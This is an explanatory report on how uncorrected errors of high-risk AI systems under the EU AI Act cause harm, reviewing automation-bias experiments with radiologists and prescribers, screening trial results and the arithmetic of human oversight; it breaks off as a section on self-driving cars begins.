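# Uncorrected errors of high-risk AI systems and the harm they do to health, safety and fundamental rights

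## How a wrong output becomes a harm

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and places its strictest product duties on "high-risk AI systems", which include software that reads medical scans, ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or matches faces. Such software makes mistakes, so the Act also requires human oversight, meaning that people monitor a system in use and can disregard, override or stop it. An incorrect output is a classification, score, recommendation or action that is false, unfounded or unlawfully discriminatory for the person or situation concerned. If nobody notices and reverses it in time, it takes effect uncorrected. It may then harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, which are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and an effective remedy.

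### Which systems count, and who is responsible

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, if that product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. A program that looks for tumours on scans can qualify this way, as a medical device. The second covers a system for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, hiring, credit scoring and public administration, whatever product the system is part of. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is never exempt.

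An AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for comment until 23 July 2026, treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because a human check does not change what the system is for. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

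Responsibility falls on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, uses the system in its own work. The overseer, the person who checks the outputs, usually works for the deployer and depends on tools that the provider built.

Under Article 14(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" that arise when people use the system as intended, or misuse it in ways that the provider could reasonably foresee. This matters most, according to the same paragraph, where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore meant to catch the errors that remain even in a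 well-engineered system.

The wording sets an aim but does not specify when it has been met. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so having a person sign off results as a formality does not qualify. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) points out that organisations often buy these systems to outperform human experts, but then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. It also notes that operators have caught such mistakes in practice.

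### What makes an output wrong

Some outputs are factual claims that someone can check. If a program marks a scan as clear when the patient has a tumour, a biopsy or a later scan will show the error, perhaps too late for the patient. In principle, an overseer could have reached the right answer on the day of the first scan.

It is harder to show that a risk score is wrong. If a system gives a person a 5% chance of being attacked and the attack happens, the score may still have been right, because about one in twenty people with that score should be expected to suffer an attack. If the score was high, the authorities stepped in and no attack followed, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Inaccurate scores can be detected only by comparing them with outcomes across a large group. If 1,000 people each had a score of 5%, about 50 attacks should follow, and 150 would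 show that the scores were far too low. An overseer reviewing a single case has no such evidence, but can look for signs that the score is unfounded, such as an outdated address or a missing police report.

Discrimination can also be invisible in a single case because it may show only in the rates across many cases. Imagine a hiring tool that rejects 60 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 equally qualified men. Ten of those 60 women lose their chance because of their sex, but the other 50 would have been rejected anyway. Each rejection can look defensible, and the individual files may not reveal who the ten are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers, separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches data from days or weeks of use and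 may have the system retrained. It gives group fairness as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. A deployer that assigns only case-by-case reviewers may have nobody who can see this kind of discrimination.

Even with all the data, someone has to decide what equal treatment means. It could mean that the tool rejects equal shares of men and women, or that it is equally accurate for both. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, observe that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so there is no clear ground truth for testing an overseer. They also think that overseeing an autonomous vehicle takes sustained vigilance, while overseeing hiring and credit decisions may call for training in ethical reasoning.

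### From output to effect

An incorrect output causes harm only after passing a series of points at which someone could have stopped it. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. One of their examples is a tool that uses a CT scan to estimate the probability of bleeding in the brain.

If the tool returns a low probability of bleeding for a patient who is bleeding, the radiologist must first notice that something is wrong. The radiologist may lack the information to do so, because the scan is in one system and the patient's symptoms are in another, or because the warning arrives after the decision. Noticing also takes attention, and even a competent radiologist can miss the error when the screen is crowded or the waiting list is long.

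A radiologist who notices a faint grey patch on the image, which could be blood or an artefact, still has to decide whether it outweighs the AI system's number. According to Gaube and colleagues, this decision is influenced by prior beliefs, experience, and the perceived consequences of being wrong or of intervening. A doctor who has seen the system be right ten times when she was wrong will need a stronger reason to contradict it the next time.

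The overseer also needs the power to act. Article 14(4) calls for overseers who can disregard, override or reverse an output and halt the system, which depends on the organisation as well as the technology. A junior doctor may see the bleed but lack permission to change the report, or have permission but want to avoid an argument. Sharing the role can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

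The correction must also come in time. If a radiologist correctly overrides the output but revises the report only the next morning, the patient may already have gone home. The time available depends almost entirely on the setting, and may range from seconds for a driver to months for a benefits office.

A wrong output that takes effect does not always cause harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes an earlier study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to the article, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. If both figures are shares of the same set of cases, most of the accepted misreadings did not lead to those treatments. Luck and later checks prevent some errors from causing harm, which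 is one reason the number of errors is a poor measure of the number of harms.

The law covers these steps unevenly. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 separate requirements and identifies the dangers each one implies. The dangers it derives from Article 14 include poor interfaces, overseers who do not understand the system, over-reliance on its outputs, and missing functions for intervening or stopping. Late intervention has no separate entry, although an override function cannot prevent harm if nobody can reach it in time. The list is one team's reading, and all four people who classified the requirements worked for the same institution and had similar engineering and research backgrounds.

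### Errors of commission and errors of omission

People who work with a machine's advice make two kinds of error. They commit an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, for instance by treating a disease the patient does not have, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both belong to automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes the classic definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the cues instead of looking carefully for themselves.

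*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that measured both errors. The researchers asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was plainly dangerous for that patient; a clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers potentially lethal and five serious. The software gave no alerts in a third of the cases and correct alerts in another third. In the rest, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false one for a safe medicine. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and the researchers had told them to double-check against a drug reference in the same system.

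Without alerting software, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases. They missed it in 77.8% when the software ran its checks but gave no alert, and in 8.3% when it gave a correct one. They also made errors of commission, leaving out a safe medicine in 7.4% of cases without the software and in 64.3% when a false alert flagged that medicine. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly affected either type of error.

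In the no-alert cases, students working unaided overlooked about half the dangers, so the software does not account for the whole 77.8%. Its failure to alert them added about 29 percentage points. The participants were also students, few of whom had trained on such systems, and no patient was at risk. However, they were well placed to catch the software's errors in one respect, because they had been warned that it made them and had the means to check.

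An overseer can catch a false alarm by checking one claim about one medicine, but to catch a missed warning they have to check the whole list of medicines as if the software were not there, which loses most of the time the software was meant to save.

### Counting what gets through

A little arithmetic connects the steps. Let N be the number of outputs and e the error rate, so that N·e outputs are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer recognises as wrong, and r the share of those that someone corrects in time. Overseers then remove N·e·d·r errors, and the number that remains is

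N·e·(1 − d·r).

The table works this through for two cases. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real system.

| | Weaker system, alert overseers | Better system, less alert overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Detected errors corrected in time (r) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that overseers detect | 1,600 | 400 |
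| Wrong outputs corrected in time | 1,440 | 360 |
| **Uncorrected outputs** | **560** | **640** |

In the left-hand column, 400 errors reach people because nobody detects them and 160 because the correction comes too late. In the right-hand column, the provider has halved the error rate, but more errors reach people because the overseers have relaxed. The improvement is lost once the detection rate drops below about 49%. Faster correction cannot make up for this, since d and r multiply. Even if staff corrected every detected error in time, a detection rate of 40% would still let 600 of 1,000 errors through.

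People need not be unusually careless to catch only 40% of errors. In the prescribing experiment of Lyell and colleagues, students caught the danger that the software failed to flag only 22% of the time and resisted its false alarms 36% of the time. A detection rate of 22% in the right-hand column would leave about 800 of the 1,000 errors in place. This is one experiment with students, and detection rates will be higher in some settings and lower in others.

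Overseers also overturn outputs that were right. In the left-hand column, 98,000 outputs are right. If overseers overturn just 1% of them, they create 980 new mistakes, and the total number of wrong outcomes rises from 560 to 1,540. That is still fewer than the 2,000 with no overseer. In the right-hand column, the same 1% rate produces 990 new mistakes and a total of 1,630, against 1,000 with no overseer, so the human check makes things worse. The break-even point, where new mistakes equal corrected ones, is about 1.5% of right outputs in the first case and under 0.4% in the second, so overseers have less room for unnecessary overrides when the system is more accurate.

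This is why Gaube and colleagues include among the aims of oversight a balance in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone. But in the CT example, a missed bleed may kill the patient, while an unnecessary override may only lead to a second reading. A hospital could reasonably accept 980 second readings to prevent 1,440 missed bleeds, or even to prevent 100. Such a trade is harder to justify in hiring or benefits, where overturning a right decision also hurts someone.

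The formula also ignores that some errors are easier to see than others. Overseers catch absurd errors more easily than plausible ones, so the 560 that remain are likely to be the most convincing of the 2,000. The formula also requires a count of wrong outputs. This is possible for tumours, but individual risk scores can't be counted as right or wrong, and predicted rates can only be compared with actual ones. Discriminatory outputs can't be counted until someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

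### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for studying how people spot something uncertain, such as a blip on a radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, with an error by the AI system as the signal. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. A suspicious overseer and a trusting one may therefore have the same sensitivity but differ greatly in how readily they report errors.

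The theory needs two rates: the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags (the detection rate d above), and the false alarm rate F, the share of right outputs flagged by mistake. With z standing for the conversion of a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)].

The symbol d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is unrelated to the detection rate d. An overseer with a higher criterion c requires more evidence before speaking up.

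Overseers who catch 80% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of right outputs have a sensitivity of about 3.2. If their detection rate then falls to 40%, they may have become worse at telling right from wrong. In that case, if they still overturn 1% of right outputs, their sensitivity has dropped to about 2.1. Or they may tell right from wrong as well as before but be more reluctant to object. Their false alarm rate then falls too, to about 0.03%, which means some 30 new mistakes instead of 990 in the right-hand column of the table. The detection rate alone cannot show which change has happened, and the two call for different help. Better information could help overseers whose sensitivity has dropped, but those who have become reluctant already have the information they need and are not acting on it.

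The rarity of errors mainly affects how willing overseers are to object. If the error rate is e, an overseer who wants to minimise the total number of missed errors and needless overrides should object only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. When half of all outputs are wrong, that ratio is 1, so any evidence favouring error is enough. At an error rate of 2% it is 49, and at 1% it is 99. An overseer who grows reluctant to object after hundreds of sound outputs in a row is behaving sensibly by this measure, but the measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a missed error is 49 times as harmful as a needless override, the right threshold at an error rate of 2% falls back to 1.

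People do shift strongly in this direction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated airport baggage in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Expertise made no detectable difference to the shift, and the earlier research it reviews found similar patterns in radiologists, security officers and novices.

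The size of that effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right, and some experiments without feedback showed no shift. Many overseers of AI systems rarely learn whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. The participants were also searching images for targets, which is much more like reviewing a machine's reading of a medical scan than checking a credit score, so the findings may not apply to credit scoring.

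Adding more checkers helps less if they share the same bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators looked for targets that appeared at different frequencies, and researchers then pooled their answers. Pooling reduced misses in most conditions. It failed in one experiment when only 10% of the items were targets, because individual annotators missed more than half of them, and majority voting increases errors when each voter is usually wrong.

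Discrimination fits the same scheme, but what counts as a signal depends on the overseer's standard of fairness. Researchers have long speculated about sensitivity and response bias in people who judge whether discrimination has occurred, and Jakob and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, as a first step towards measuring both. Where the unfairness shows only across many decisions, as with the hiring tool that rejects ten women too many in each hundred, a more suspicious overseer would not solve the problem. A single file contains almost no evidence of the unfairness, so an overseer with a lower criterion would only overturn more rejections at random.

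## Doctors who follow a wrong reading of a scan

Several experiments have tested whether radiologists notice when an AI system reads a scan wrongly. Radiologists interpret scans for a living, whereas the students in the prescribing experiment had little training on the kind of software they used. The researchers usually invent the AI's output or select cases that a real system got wrong, because real errors are too rare to study in a small sample. The results therefore show how doctors respond to an error, but not how often such errors occur in a hospital.

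### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 are suspicious enough to call for a biopsy. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was controlled by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

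The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
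| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist got two or three of the 12 mammograms for which the system suggested the wrong category right, and a very experienced one got five or six. Each group also gave the wrong category to nearly one in five of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right, so none of the groups simply copied the system. The inexperienced radiologists departed from right suggestions about as often (20.3%) as they reached the right answer despite a wrong one (19.8%).

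Diagnostic Imaging reports that they also rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. When the system suggested too high a category, which in practice could mean an unnecessary biopsy, they leaned towards it significantly more than either of the other groups. Dratsch had expected less experienced readers to follow wrong suggestions but was surprised that the very experienced ones did too, he said in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

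The experiment had no session without AI, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, the right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones removed about 40. If the unaided figure was 40%, the right suggestions added about 40 points and the wrong ones removed about 20. The strict scoring also counted choosing category 2 instead of 1 as an error, although the patient's care would probably have been the same.

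In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not measure the effect in routine screening. The high error rate certainly increases the number of mistakes, but it may not increase the tendency to go along with each one, since people become less willing to object when errors are rare.

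### The same doctors with and without AI

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing baseline, which is how radiologists perform without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, each image was labelled "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. The researchers had made 12 of these labels wrong, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal.

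In two sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that they would be deleted. In one of the "on file" sessions, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's label was "abnormal". One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis covers the other five.

| Session | Missed cancers, among the four wrongly labelled "normal" | Unnecessary CT scans, among the eight wrongly labelled "abnormal" |
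|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Working alone, the five radiologists found the four cancers in almost every reading. After a false all-clear, they missed them in between a fifth and a third of readings. This comparison is more informative than the one in the mammography experiment because the same doctors read the same images each time, and most of their later errors were on cancers they had found when working alone. But each session included only 20 readings of these cancers, and the 95% confidence interval around the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

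Keeping the AI's results on file made radiologists more likely to follow its false alarms (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels legally safer, because if a radiologist contradicts it and turns out to be wrong, there is evidence of the disagreement. They acknowledge that nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit.

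The share of missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box, even though images labelled "normal" never had a box. The researchers suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the flagged images and left them more attention for the rest. However, the session with boxes always came last. By then the radiologists had seen every image three times, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement.

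A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI tool and its real mistakes. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the readers went through the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The analysis covers 60 cases, including 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something suspicious.

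Without the tool, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 39% when they used it. This increase of 32 percentage points in their miss rate is close to the 29 points that a missing alert added in the prescribing experiment, although the tasks have little in common. When the readers used the tool, their eyes also settled on fewer points per second on these cancers (0.44 against 0.47) and rested on each for slightly less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advises radiologists to treat scans without any AI marks as possibly the riskiest kind, because the lack of marks can make them search less thoroughly than usual.

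The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect to those in Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool falsely marked when they used it, and 21% when they did not. This may be because the tool shows how suspicious each marked area is. It scores areas out of 100 and marks those that score at least 10. On one healthy mammogram, it marked two areas at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers flagged that mammogram unaided, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them, whereas readers in the chest X-ray experiment saw only the word "abnormal", with no indication of degree.

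Radiologists who concentrate on the areas an AI tool marks will pay less attention to the rest of the scan. In an earlier eye-tracking study, described by RSNA (2025), AI support improved breast cancer detection and helped radiologists devote more attention to suspicious areas. The same shift in attention could explain the missed cancers in the experiment of Taib and colleagues, where the tool had left the suspicious area unmarked.

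### Where the effect is smaller

Experience protected doctors more in a study of brain scans than in the mammography experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, in 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These AI errors were false alarms, which the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study also resisted, so the result does not show that experts are safe from being misled when the AI misses an aneurysm.

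Radiology trainees changed their minds much less often in a study in which they had to commit to an answer first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees rated 112 mammography examinations. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their own earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system, and they changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the trainees recognised 72.0% in the first reading and 82.3% in the second. These two percentages don't measure how many cancers the trainees found, because the standard was the experts' opinion. The study also had no second reading without AI, so it cannot separate the AI's influence from the effect of looking again.

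The 9.7% also can't be compared with the figures from the mammography experiment, because it covers every reading, and the AI gave the trainees no reason to change most of them. In that experiment, Dratsch and colleagues reported separately on the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, which are the cases where an overseer matters.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. Each participant judged three examinations of arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The model had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but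 not when the AI was wrong or when students judged images that showed an injury or disease.

Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, even though nobody told them the correct diagnoses. They formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's and may have noticed how often the two differed. The radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. Doctors who use a system that is usually right are in a similar position to those radiologists.

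It is also unclear whether doctors defer to machines in particular. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A hospital that replaced the AI with a second doctor's opinion would still face some of the same deference.

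### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a whole diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues tested the influence of such advice on 44 physicians in a randomised trial published in 2026. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on six invented patients. According to NEJM Clinician, one group received error-free suggestions and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Sánchez reports that the errors were in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants used ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

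The newsletter AI-Rx gives a score of 84.9% for the control group and 14 percentage points less for the group that received wrong advice, figures that appear to come from this trial. It attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice. As in the mammography experiment, part of the gap could be due to good advice raising the control group's score. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the training was useless. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but this matters less than it would in a test of accuracy because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

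Doctors may also fail to benefit when the model is right. Sánchez reports a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave about half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for complex cases, while the rest used conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

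A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a model's diagnosis requires much of the reasoning the doctor would have needed to reach one alone. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this difference explains why AI has helped more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious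 findings for the radiologists.

According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44.2%. The detection rate alone could be misleading, because AI might help radiologists find some cancers while causing them to overlook others. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

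*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or roughly 82 women and 93 women. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior", or acceptably close to normal screening, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met this standard.

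The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction reported by ecancer is the central estimate, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The evidence that AI improves sensitivity is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers found in the AI group and 73.8% of those found in the other group (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

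In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Earlier detection may help the patient, but if the cancer would never have caused trouble, it leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the long-term effect of AI-supported screening on health is still unknown.

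### How average benefit can hide individual harm

The missed cancers in the experiments could reflect a real danger even though MASAI did not go badly. Taib and colleagues looked separately at cancers that the AI had missed, whereas MASAI counted all cancers, and a good system's marks will help with most of them.

Suppose that 1,000 women at screening have cancer, and the AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Suppose its marks raise radiologists' detection of the 900 from 75% to 85%. For the 100 it misses, the table uses the fall in detection from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues measured. The other numbers are invented.

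| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI marks | 675 | 765 | +90 |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | 71 | 39 | −32 |
| **All 1,000 cancers** | **746** | **804** | **+58** |

Screening finds 58 more cancers overall, but at least 32 women are wrongly told they are clear when radiologists would have found their cancers without the AI. A hospital that tracks only its total detection rate would see the improvement but not these missed cancers.

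Whether the marks help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it marks 90% of cancers, the marks need to raise detection of those cancers by only about 3.6 percentage points to make up for the lower detection of the unmarked ones. In the test set of Taib and colleagues, the tool marked only 26 of 40 cancers, so the gain would have to exceed 17 points. An experiment with many AI errors can therefore show overall harm from a system that would help in practice.

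The MASAI trial puts some limit on how large the harm could be. If radiologists had become much less careful when the AI raised no concern, many of the cancers they overlooked should have appeared later as interval cancers, and the trial ruled out a large increase in those. But it tested one system in one national programme. It also cannot identify which women fared worse than they would have under the other arrangement, since each mammogram was read under only one of the two.

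### Detection after doctors become used to AI

A doctor can find what the AI missed only if she searches about as well as she would without it. This skill might weaken if she rarely has to use it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, cited by Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

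Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

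Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so trends over time, seasonal differences or a change in the kind of patient could explain the decline, as Sánchez points out. A change in patients is a particular worry because, once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from those examined before, for instance if staff keep the software for cases they consider difficult. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline would last, and the cause could be lower effort rather than lost skill. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of skill loss. A trial that introduced AI to randomly chosen doctors first, and tested everyone without it, would address most of these problems.

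Even if the decline is real, patients still benefit when their doctors have the software switched on. The danger would be greatest when the software fails or is unavailable, or when it misses a growth and the doctor is no longer searching as carefully.

### From errors to injuries

Tracing an injury to an AI system is harder than counting wrong answers in an experiment. The misread heart traces described earlier come closest to a full account, from a wrong automated diagnosis to unnecessary drugs. Other evidence shows that a system performed badly in hospitals but doesn't identify the patients it harmed.

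Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. These figures don't show how many patients came to harm, since staff may have recognised sepsis from other signs. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which hid the overall failure.

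Bias can stay hidden in the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' need for care. The researchers found this disparity in the program's actual scores for 49,618 patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and in a simulation that used a direct measure of illness, their share rose to 46.5%.

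In a September 2026 opinion article in the BMJ, which Sánchez cites, Daniel Sokol writes that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. He adds that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about the misuse of AI. Nothing in the account indicates that a court or regulator has upheld any of these claims or referrals.

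To show that an uncorrected AI error injured a patient, an investigator would have to establish that the output was wrong, that the doctor relied on it, that she would have decided differently without it, and that the different decision would have prevented the harm. The experiments suggest it is often plausible that a doctor would have decided differently, but they cannot establish this for a particular doctor and scan. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. This record would help an investigator most if it also included what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer.

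## Drivers who must catch a machine's error within seconds

Someone overseeing a self-driving car has to work out what is wrong while the car keeps moving, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading can look at the scan again.

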